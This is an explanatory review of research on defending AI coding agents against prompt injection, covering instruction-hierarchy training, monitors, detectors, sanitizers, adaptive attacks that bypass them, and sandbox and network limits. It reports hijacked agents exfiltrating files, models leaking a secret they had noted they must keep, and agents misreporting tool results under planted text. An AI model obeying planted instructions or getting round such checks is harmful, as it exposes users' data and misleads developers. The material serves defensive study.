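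The words "by default" allow for delegation. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that requires an agent to obey an authenticated permission checker. The checker's output then has authority because the system prompt granted it, whereas a document that merely claims to contain an official decision has none. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to follow the README's setup steps gives those steps some authority, though presumably not enough to permit sending passwords to a stranger.

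### Reserved delimiters and preference training

*StruQ* (2024) divided the input more simply, into one part for instructions and one for data. A program called the front end marks the two parts with reserved delimiters and removes any copies of those delimiters from the data, so an outsider can't forge the boundary. The researchers fine-tuned models to follow instructions only in the first part. These models resisted a wide range of attacks written by people, but were less secure against text that a program had optimised to defeat them.

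*SecAlign* (2024) kept the delimiters and the filter but changed the training. Each training example has an input with a planted instruction, a preferred answer that follows the real instruction, and a rejected answer that follows the planted one. In one, the task is to write a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and the data also contains a question about dinosaurs. A program can build such examples by joining existing texts, without hand labelling. In about 90 per cent of them the planted instruction comes after the data, and in the rest it also imitates the prompt's formatting.

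SecAlign trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises the loss

*L* = −E[ log σ( β · Δ*r* ) ]

where

Δ*r* = log( π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) )

*x* is the input, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. The model in training gives an answer the probability π, and a frozen copy from before training gives it π₀. Δ*r* measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales Δ*r*. At the start of training the two models are identical, so Δ*r* is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, a Δ*r* of 20 reduces the loss to about 0.13.

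*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign reduced the success of both handwritten and optimised attacks to about zero, but also breaks defences of this type with attacks designed around the models' internal architecture. A later version, MetaSecAlign, also lost most of its protection on long documents. Near-zero attack success on short, familiar inputs was evidently a poor predictor of how well these defences would work on other inputs.

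### Reinforcement learning against a live attacker

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to conflicts between system and user instructions. The researchers took requests with rules that can be checked automatically and rewrote some so that the user contradicted the system prompt. They then trained models to reason about how the user's request related to the system prompt before answering.

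OpenAI's version adds an attacker that adapts during training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start from a formal rule. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses acceptable to the *i*-th source, counting down from the system prompt. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system prompt requires JSON (a structured data format), the user asks for a list of colours, and a tool output contains an instruction to answer in plain prose. The first two instructions allow only a list of colours in JSON. Plain prose would conflict with them, so the model should ignore the instruction in the tool output.

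Each training task has a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that grades the response. An attacking model without safety training fills the slot. It drafts a message, tests it on the current version of the model in training, and revises it based on the grade, until it stops or runs out of attempts. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and the grades determine how its weights change. The tasks are deliberately easy, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure nearly always means the model obeyed the wrong source.

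A model could also score well by refusing whenever it sees a password. To prevent this, some tasks include harmless requests that look forbidden, and a refusal counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent.

| GPT-5 Mini | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
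|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Resistance on OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44 | 100 |
| Resistance on CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88 | 91 |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2 | 11.7 |
| Difficult science questions answered correctly | 83 | 83 |
| Conversations preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score | 46 | 40 |

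The perfect score comes from a fixed set of attacks, so the results against human attackers are more informative. OpenAI recruited 127 remote workers and paid bounties for successful attacks. They made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, but the success rate per attempt fell from 1.5 to 0.4 per cent. The researchers also trained an attacking model against the trained model with its weights frozen, and the attacker's success rate climbed gradually. The training makes successful attacks harder to find, but an attacker who can keep learning will probably find some.

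### Five levels and unequal mistakes

Standard preference training treats every violation as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a web page overriding the platform's safety policy is worse than one overriding a user's request. They number five levels from 0 to 4: platform rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output. This gives ten pairs of levels that can conflict. Their loss subtracts an offset:

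*L* = −E[ log σ( β · Δ*r* − δ(*i*, *j*) ) ], with δ(*i*, *j*) = α · (*j* − *i*) · (4 − *i*)

Level *i* should take priority over the conflicting level *j*. A larger offset requires training to separate the good answer from the bad one by a wider margin. With α at 0.3, the offset is 4.8 when tool output conflicts with the platform's rules, but only 0.3 when it conflicts with the user's message. The method also adds a signal to each token's embedding to mark the token's level, much as ASIDE marks data tokens.

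| Llama 3.1 8B | Conflicts resolved correctly (%) | Same conflicts without level markers (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5 | 66.0 | 4.4 |
| Standard preference training | 81.4 | 79.0 | 12.0 |
| With the offset | 83.8 | 79.3 | 5.7 |

The first column overstates the improvement because the untrained model had never seen the new level markers and gave an empty response to about half of these prompts. On the same conflicts in plain text, training with the offset raised the score by only 13 percentage points.

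The offset helped mainly by reducing needless refusals. It resolved conflicts only slightly better than standard training, and Bolliger and Jäger trained each version only once, so the difference may be due to chance. Neighbouring levels were the hardest to rank, at 72 per cent correct, compared with 98 per cent for platform rules against tool output. When the researchers removed the level signal from a related version, it refused 58 per cent of harmless prompts. They did not test adaptive attacks or agents that take real actions.

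### One email, two readings

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) uses an example to show why a fixed division between instructions and data doesn't work for an agent. A system prompt forbids sharing project details outside a company called ACME, and an outsider emails to ask when the next model will be released. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the question is data, and the agent should report it. If the user has asked the agent to answer new emails, the same question is in effect an instruction to reveal the release date, which the system prompt forbids.

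In their formal account, a message *m* in a context *C* has an instruction part and a data part, and both depend on *C*. Let *I*(*C*) be all the instructions in the context. The ones the model should act on are

*A*(*C*) = *I*(*C*) minus every instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one in *I*(*C*)

Kariyappa and Suh define conflict broadly: an instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one if it contradicts it or calls for an action outside what the higher-ranked sources have authorised. The second condition matters because planted text often contradicts nothing. For example, if the user asks the agent to fix a bug, a line in the README might tell it to upload a private file as well. Taken literally, the rule in *IH-Challenge* would let the agent do both. Kariyappa and Suh's definition excludes the upload because the user never authorised it, while running the project's tests would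 normally be within the scope of the task. The model still has to judge what the user would have authorised, which it can't work out from the ranking alone.

### Where the process fails, and two repairs

On this account, a model can break the hierarchy by overlooking a relevant instruction, by noticing both instructions but ranking them wrongly, or by ranking them correctly in its reasoning but disobeying the higher-ranked one. Kariyappa and Suh looked for these failures in the written reasoning of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They placed zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system rule and a user request that conflicted with it. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what happens inside a model, so the diagnosis is approximate.

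Violations generally increased with distance. With no exchanges in between, Qwen mostly ranked the instructions wrongly, but it overlooked the system rule more often as the distance grew. This supports the suspicion that rules near the start of a long context lose influence. Claude's failures on safety tasks were mostly of the third kind. In one safety example, a model noted that it must not reveal a secret code, then rewrote its instructions as a program outline that included the code.

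In a separate test that suggested a remedy, the system prompt required Gemma to answer in English, and the user later asked for French. Gemma kept to English 62 per cent of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. Yet when the researchers asked it whether the latest message conflicted with an earlier rule, it almost always recognised that it did.

They built two monitors on this finding, both using the same model as the agent. One checks the input while the main response is being generated. If it finds a conflict, it discards that response, adds a warning and starts again. The other checks the finished draft and has the model rewrite any draft that breaks a rule.

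| | Input monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Can catch correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer | No | Yes |
| Fewer rule-following violations, fixed conflicts | Smaller reduction | 81–99% |
| Fewer successful adaptive attacks, GPT-5.3 | 45% | 30% |
| Fewer successful adaptive attacks, Gemma 4 31B | 56% | 49% |
| Increase in median response time | 17% | 48% |

These tests mostly involve conflicts between a user's instructions and a system prompt. Kariyappa and Suh used AgentDojo to test injections in tool output. Either monitor reduced attack success against Gemma from 3.7 per cent to zero without lowering task completion. Attack success against GPT-5.3 and Claude was already at or near zero, so there was little benefit to measure for them on AgentDojo.

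In the adaptive tests, the input monitor detected almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, and the model broke the rule despite the warning. A harness that stopped the agent at the warning would have blocked the detected attacks, but it would also interrupt legitimate work. With Claude, the monitor gave unnecessary warnings on 12.2 per cent of harmless rule-following prompts, compared with 2.4 per cent for GPT-5.3 and 0.2 per cent for Gemma.

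### How reliably models rank two sources

McCauley and colleagues at the AI security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations in July 2026. Their benchmark has 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user challenges the system prompt. In others, a tool output contains an instruction the user didn't authorise, such as one planted in a repository's README. The table shows how often some of the models followed the higher-ranked source.

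| Model | System over user (%) | User over tool output (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6 | 93.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

Grok's results show that obeying the system prompt is weak evidence that a model will resist planted text. Resistance also varied widely with the kind of instruction. On average, models resisted 80 per cent of planted instructions to disclose information, 50 per cent of those to change the format or language of the answer, and 45 per cent of those to misreport what a tool had returned. Misreporting is dangerous in a coding agent because a false report about a file or a test result could lead a developer to accept bad code.

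In a sample of 10,000 responses that had resisted a planted instruction, the model fully completed the user's task in 79 per cent and substantially completed it in another 17 per cent, so most of the resistance did not come from refusing to work. Because the planted texts were fixed templates, even a score of 100 per cent doesn't show that a model would resist someone who adapts the wording to it. All the models in the table except Gemma have newer successors or versions that this test did not cover.

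### Steering a model without retraining it

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to enforce the ranking by changing a model's internal calculations while it runs. As a model reads a prompt, it stores numbers called values for each token and uses them when it writes. The method, V-Steer, finds the parts of the network where a lower-ranked instruction has more influence than a higher-ranked one. In those parts, it multiplies the stored values of the higher-ranked text by 3.5 and those of the lower-ranked text by 0.25.

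In simple conflicts between a system prompt and a user, this raised compliance on open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from below 18 per cent to 70–92 per cent. The gains were smaller on IHEval, a broader benchmark that includes tool output. Qwen2.5 32B's score rose from 42.8 to 65.6 per cent with V-Steer and a reminder in the prompt, close to the 65.2 per cent from a rival method that retrains the model. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 47.6 per cent.

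V-Steer hardly slows the model but can make it less capable. A simple version that weakens the whole user message lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.1 to 57.6 per cent. A gentler setting limited the loss to about 2 points and still raised compliance in one test from 7 to 61 per cent. The more precise version requires information about which words conflict, which a coding agent would seldom have in advance. Weakening a whole tool output instead could make the agent misread the file it was supposed to fix.

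### Too few levels for too many sources

A coding agent may receive rules from its vendor, an employer, several nested instruction files, skills and other agents. A few role labels can't express every difference in trust between these sources. Zhang and colleagues therefore attached a numbered rank to each instruction and tested whether models could follow a ranking with as many as 12 levels. Their benchmark, published in April 2026, has 853 tasks. In the coding half, a model has to write a working program while resolving conflicting instructions on things like indentation and naming.

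Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 42.7 per cent of tasks correct. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.2 per cent, although both did very well when McCauley and colleagues tested them on conflicts between two sources. One mistake fails the whole task, so a model that handled each of 13 instructions correctly 94 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 45 per cent of tasks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that flaws in the benchmark could limit even a perfect model to around 80 per cent.

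Still, the number of levels itself made the tasks harder. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model, when the researchers went from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with many conflicts while keeping the number of rules to obey constant. GPT-5.4's accuracy on coding tasks rose from 15.5 per cent without reasoning to 60.9 per cent at the highest reasoning setting.

The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. Writing the ranks as scores, with the highest score winning, lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on coding tasks by 8.4 points. For five of the six models tested, small changes to the scores altered the outcome of at least 8 per cent of tasks, even though the order of the scores stayed the same. None of these tasks involved an attacker. The results cast doubt on how reliably a model can follow a ranking that its harness states in the prompt,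 such as the seven-level one in Mistral Vibe.

Finer ranks also would not distinguish a maintainer's line from a stranger's in the same README unless the harness knew who wrote each line and had a policy on whom to trust. Zhang and colleagues assume that someone has already assigned the ranks correctly.

### When the label is wrong

Training teaches a model to defer to certain labels, so it gives text the wrong authority when the label is wrong. In role spoofing, text under a tool label misleads the model into treating it as the user's. A harness can cause the same confusion by putting outside text under a higher-authority label. He et al. found that six coding-agent harnesses could all give outside text more authority than its origin justified, which undermined both the model's training and automatic permission checks.

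Better obedience to the hierarchy would make this problem worse. Gemini CLI put a repository's instruction file in the system prompt, so a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would have given a stranger's instruction in that file priority over the user's request.

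## Do warnings, filters and detectors stop injected text?

Warnings, filters and detectors stop many ordinary injections, but an attacker who studies a particular defence and keeps adjusting the text usually gets past it. Developers like these defences because they don't require retraining the model or redesigning the agent. When the harness presents untrusted text to the model, it can add a warning or mark the text. It can also inspect each tool output before adding it to the context, and remove or block whatever looks suspicious.

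### Warnings, markers and repeated requests

The simplest defence is a line in the system prompt that tells the model not to follow instructions in documents. Delimiters mark where the untrusted text starts and stops. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues extended the marking to the whole text in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In datamarking, the harness replaces every space with an unusual character, so each word carries a mark. In encoding, it converts the text to a string of letters and digits, using a scheme such as base64, for the model to decode. The system prompt explains the change in both cases.

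Hines and colleagues planted an instruction to reply with a particular keyword in 1,000 documents. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, about 60 per cent of the attacks succeeded. A warning hardly lowered that rate, delimiters roughly halved it, datamarking cut it to about 3 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not lower scores on four standard language tests, but GPT-3.5 made many mistakes with encoded text. They also note that datamarking may not suit code, presumably because spaces can carry meaning there, as in Python.

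Spotlighting is meant to show the model where text came from, but it may work mostly by making planted instructions harder to read. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a marker every eight characters, which worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction.

In *pikit*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine prompt defences on the coding agent Pi in September 2026. They tried 35 planted tasks with each of the nine combinations of attack and channel that had worked best in earlier screening, making about 315 attempts per defence.

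| Defence | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Warning with examples | 0.3 |
| Stated ranking of sources | 0.3 |
| Spotlighting | 1.0 |
| Self-reminder | 1.3 |
| Plain warning | 1.9 |
| Delimiters | 1.9 |
| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 2.2 |
| Repeating the request | 3.2 |
| Random sequences around the text | 3.2 |

Averaged over all nine defences, attack success fell from 6.00 to 1.69 per cent, a relative reduction of 71.8 per cent. Ying and colleagues describe this as the result of a "prevention pipeline", but they tested each defence separately, so the figure doesn't show what the defences would achieve together. The order of the best defences is also uncertain, since the top four let through between one and four attacks each. If the researchers also used the undefended runs to choose the combinations, part of the drop could be chance, because unusually high results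 tend to fall when a test is repeated. The attacks were fixed, and the paper does not name the model.

### Removing suspect text

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, proposed finding planted instructions by first having a model obey them where it can do no harm. A small model receives the document with an order to follow any instructions in it, and generates a single token. The program then reads the model's attention weights, internal numbers that determine how much each input token contributes to the output. Token *k* receives the score

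*s*ₖ = maxₗ [ (1/*H*) Σₕ *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*) ]

where *a*ₖ(*l*, *h*) is the weight on that token in attention head *h* of layer *l*, and *H* is the number of heads in a layer. The program smooths the scores, groups neighbouring high ones and deletes the highest-scoring group if it exceeds a threshold. It repeats this up to five times, and the main model receives whatever is left.

On six sets of long documents, PISanitizer reduced the success rate of attacks from 27–100 per cent to 0–4 per cent, and cleaning took about 1.8 seconds. PISanitizer sometimes deletes harmless text too. In a task that asked for the next line of a program, the score was 0.42 with no attack and no defence, but 0.35 to 0.40 after PISanitizer had cleaned attacked inputs.

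PISanitizer assumes that a document contains no instructions the agent needs, which is often false for a coding agent. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDyn, the benchmark in which some tasks depend on helpful instructions from third parties. Attack success fell from 40 to 7 per cent, but task completion also fell, from 56 to 43 per cent. PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find and delete injections, reduced attack success to 1 per cent and task completion to 6 per cent.

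Tool-result parsing selects the data an agent needs instead of looking for text that seems hostile. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), the model states before each tool call what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. A separate call to the model then extracts only that data from the tool's output and passes it to the agent. If the agent needs a long passage, such as a whole email, a second module checks whether the passage triggers a tool call when shown to the model. If it does, the model deletes the words responsible.

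Together, the two modules cut the average attack success rate on AgentDojo from 8–10 per cent to 0–0.34 per cent across three open models. These averages include runs with no attack, which count as zero, so the rates under attack are about a third higher. The best-performing model, Qwen3 32B, completed 84 per cent of ordinary tasks without the defence and 37 or 45 per cent with it, depending on the order of the modules.

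Parsing also misses false data in the right format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a user asks the agent to pay a doctor, and planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address passes every format check. An error message that names a malicious package could mislead a coding agent in the same way.

### Detectors

A detector is usually a small classifier that scores each tool output before the model reads it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model to ensure that the clean outputs contained no injected text. The study also used BIPIA, an older collection of attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

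The first two columns of figures below use each detector's default setting. For the other three columns, Liu adjusted each detector to flag 1 per cent of clean items.

| Detector | Clean AgentDojo outputs flagged (%) | Clean AgentDojo tasks blocked (%) | Attacks caught, AgentDojo (%) | Attacks caught, τ-bench (%) | Attacks caught, BIPIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
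| PIGuard | 29.5 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

If the detector flags any of a task's outputs, the whole task counts as blocked. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated.

A detector's success on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its success on another. Liu attributes this to the form of the training data. PIGuard had trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Its training data also included most of the attacks used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When those attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught them no more often than attacks that were not in its training data. Horizon-Labs had trained on text that resembles tool output.

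None of these tests used the output of a coding agent, so a developer can't assume that Horizon-Labs would do as well on such output. Prompt Guard 2 raised few false alarms in Liu's tests but wrongly flagged 73 per cent of harmless documents in LongPIBench's code-review task. Liu left out two other detectors because they flagged every harmless passage from a README. Technical writing often causes false alarms because it is full of commands. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a combined defence wrongly flagged 5.7 per cent of legitimate texts, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as documentation of system commands.

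In the pikit tests, simple rules avoided false alarms but caught few attacks. A search for known attack phrases caught none of 315 attacks, and a check for repetitive text caught 17.8 per cent. A rule that flagged anything over 2,000 characters caught 11.1 per cent without a false alarm, but only because none of the clean samples was that long. Many source files are longer, so the rule would flag them even when they are clean.

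### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless items. On GitHub, the search for hidden text found about one attack in 3.3 million items. Among that many items the detector would raise about 33,000 false alarms, and it would have a 90 per cent chance of catching the one attack. If *p* is the share of items that are attacks, *c* the share of attacks caught and *f* the share of harmless items flagged, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

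*c* · *p* / ( *c* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*) )

or about 1 in 37,000 here. For half of all alarms to be genuine, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless item in 3.7 million. The GitHub rate is a minimum, but even if attacks were a hundred times as common, there would be 330 false alarms for each one.

Researchers find the same effect at much higher attack rates. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), the share of one detector's alarms that were genuine fell from 89 per cent when 10 per cent of inputs were attacks to 7 per cent when 0.1 per cent were. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless session 88 per cent of the time. When 2 per cent of sessions contained attacks, it raised 12 false alarms for every true one.

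A noisy detector can still help where attacks are common. If one in a hundred issues sent to a well-known project's sorting agent were hostile, the detector in the example would raise only about one false alarm per attack. A noisy detector can also help when a false alarm does little harm, for instance if it triggers a slower check instead of stopping the agent. Nakibly and Babo could search GitHub with a fast model that flagged about 800 texts for every attack they eventually confirmed, because slower checks followed.

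### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of the results so far come from fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, drawn from automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success near zero.

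| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, sandwiching | Mark the text or repeat the request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the real instruction | 96% |
| ProtectAI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | Detect injections | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 71% |
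| DataSentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with and without the user's request | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| RPO, Circuit Breakers | Resist jailbreaks | 96–100% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent. On a subset of the scenarios, the human participants together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. Many texts that got past detectors looked harmless, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also flag much more legitimate text.

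In the tests, the attacker had large computing resources and, against the detectors, received a score after every attempt. Few real attackers would get such feedback from a company's agent, but several of these detectors are free to download, so an attacker could practise against a private copy. For spotlighting, the paper describes the version with delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had themselves advised against, so the result doesn't show how well datamarking or encoding would do. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as part of a broader defence.

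### Replies and later tests

PISanitizer's designers tested it against six adaptive attacks in 2025, and none succeeded more than 4 per cent of the time. Five months later, in *PIArena*, several of the same researchers used a new adaptive attack that raised the average success rate against it from 4 to 86 per cent. In *PISmith*, a related group, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), trained a language model to attack defences and tested it on the same 13 sets of tasks. The table combines the two studies, which both used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, as the target.

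| Defence | Task score with no attack | Fixed attack (%) | PIArena's adaptive attack (%) | PISmith, single attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 72–85 | 99 | 92 |
| Warning | 73 | 83 | 98 | 92 |
| Repeating the request | 74 | 76 | 97 | 91 |
| PromptArmor | 74 | 58 | 92 | 92 |
| PISanitizer | 74 | 4 | 86 | Not tested |
| PIGuard | 72 | 22 | 79 | 82 |
| Prompt Guard | 66 | 25 | 92 | 89 |
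| DataFilter, a model trained to delete injections | 63 | 22 | 58 | 49 |
| DataSentinel | 55 | 12 | 45 | 52 |
| Attention Tracker, a detector that reads attention weights | 15 | 0 | 1 | Not tested |

The defences that blocked the most attacks also disrupted ordinary work the most. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack because it flagged most harmless text too. Stronger models resist better, but adaptive attacks still succeed against them far more often than fixed ones. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks on GPT-5 nano succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time, while single attempts by PISmith, an adaptive attack, succeeded 24 per cent of the time, and 52 per cent after broader training.

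Current models are also vulnerable to injected text. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in its tests, resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries and 66 per cent at the largest budget.

Some newer defences have reportedly done better against adaptive attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether untrusted text caused the agent's tool call. Its designers tested it with attacks adapted from Nasr and colleagues' methods, and far fewer succeeded than against other defences. Attack success against PIGuard, which they tested for comparison, rose from 5 to 52 per cent. *SpanGuard* (2026) divides each tool output into blocks and checks whether the instructions in each one are authorised. Two kinds of adaptive search succeeded against it 12.9 and 0 per cent of the time. These results are encouraging,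 but they come from the designers' own tests, as does PISanitizer's 4 per cent.

An attack may fail only because the attacker's method was weak. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a training method, reports an adaptive attack that made no progress against most of the models tested. The paper does not treat this as evidence of robustness, because the attack never received a signal it could learn from.

### Cleaning by fixed rules

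Detectors and sanitizers such as PISanitizer estimate whether a text is hostile, so an attacker can look for wording that changes the estimate. Deterministic cleaning applies a fixed rule regardless of what the text means. For example, a harness can delete HTML comments, invisible characters or copies of its own reserved markers, and rewording the text won't prevent the deletion. Deleting HTML comments was enough to stop every attack in Nakibly and Babo's collection.

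Fixed rules can also check a model's output. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter allowed no leaks in 15,000 adaptive attacks by users. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds. But a filter on the model's replies would not stop a coding agent from sending a password to a stranger through a shell command.

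Cleaning removes only what its rules cover. For example, a rule that removes HTML comments misses white text on a white background, and rules for hidden text don't remove visible instructions. Cleaning also does little against false statements that contain no instructions. In PIArena's tests, planting such statements misled the undefended model 81 per cent of the time. PISanitizer reduced this to 67 per cent, and PIGuard did not reduce it.

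Visible text can also lead to harm even when the text itself is harmless. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups that looked like ordinary sign-in or verification notices, with buttons that led to the attacker's page or file. Adaptive versions succeeded about 92 per cent of the time on average, across 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. The only hidden part was the address behind the button, and a cleaning rule that deleted such addresses would also break legitimate links.

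## How can the software around the model limit the damage?

The software around the model can make many attacks harmless even when they fool the model. It can keep secrets out of the agent's reach, block the routes data could leave by, or refuse actions that untrusted text has influenced. The strictest designs have stopped all or nearly all attacks in published tests without recognising hostile text. They also block a lot of legitimate work, especially in coding, where an agent's next step often depends on what it has just read.

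### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argued that an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An agent without private data has nothing to leak, one that reads only trusted text never receives the attacker's instructions, and one that can't communicate externally can't send out what it has collected. Willison considers avoiding this combination the only way for people who connect tools from different sources to stay safe, since no vendor controls which tools they combine.

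Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, such as human approval. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes any change the agent makes. The Rule of Two therefore covers an agent that inserts a backdoor or deletes a database without sending anything to the attacker, which the trifecta does not.

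Suppose an agent is fixing a failing test on a developer's laptop. It reads a README and libraries written by strangers, it can open the developer's SSH key, and it can edit files and reach the internet. It therefore has all three properties under either description, and the developer could remove any one of them.

| Property removed | What the developer changes | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
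| Untrusted text | The agent reads only files by authors the company trusts | Public bug reports, online documentation and most outside libraries |
| Private data and sensitive systems | The agent works on public code in an isolated machine without credentials | Private code and internal services |
| Changes and outside communication | The agent has no network access, and a person reviews its edits before anyone uses them | Package installation, web searches and the ability to publish its own work |

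Cutting off the network is enough to break the trifecta. The Rule of Two also requires the review, because the agent's edits could still do harm.

In Meta's example, a coding agent works on a company's internal systems, and a filter removes untrusted text by checking who wrote each piece of data before the agent receives it. A person can let through anything the filter wrongly excluded. The filter needs a reliable record of authorship, which the usual file-reading tools don't provide.

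An agent can also change which properties it has during a session. Meta describes one that starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally when it opens internal systems. Any planted text would remain in its context and could still distort its answer. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent this, and that a user may approve a dangerous action without reading the warning.

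### Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A sandbox can enforce limits on an agent whatever the model outputs, but only for the tools it covers. Codex's sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers. Google's Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a similar gap in November 2025. It blocked the agent's file-reading tools from opening certain private files, but the agent could still read them through the terminal.

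An agent's output can also cause harm later. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a July finding that trusted programs outside a sandbox may act on files an agent has written inside it. A harness would therefore have to treat the agent's output as untrusted too.

Willison argues in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that outside communication is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to restrict. Many products restrict it with an allowlist of network addresses the agent may contact. But an allowlist doesn't control whose account receives the data at a permitted address. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, could contact Anthropic's servers. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that a hijacked agent could upload the user's files there to an attacker's account. Antigravity's default allowlist included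 a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests.

The web tool in Anthropic's Claude chat application was under a stricter rule and could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul had used links on fetched pages to learn a user's name, home city and employer from which ones the model followed. Anthropic then stopped the tool from opening such links.

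OpenAI introduced an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026. It restricts outgoing requests that could carry private data, but planted text can still reach the model and affect its answers. Willison approves of it because fixed rules, rather than an AI model, decide which requests to allow. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at higher risk but acknowledges it makes ChatGPT less useful.

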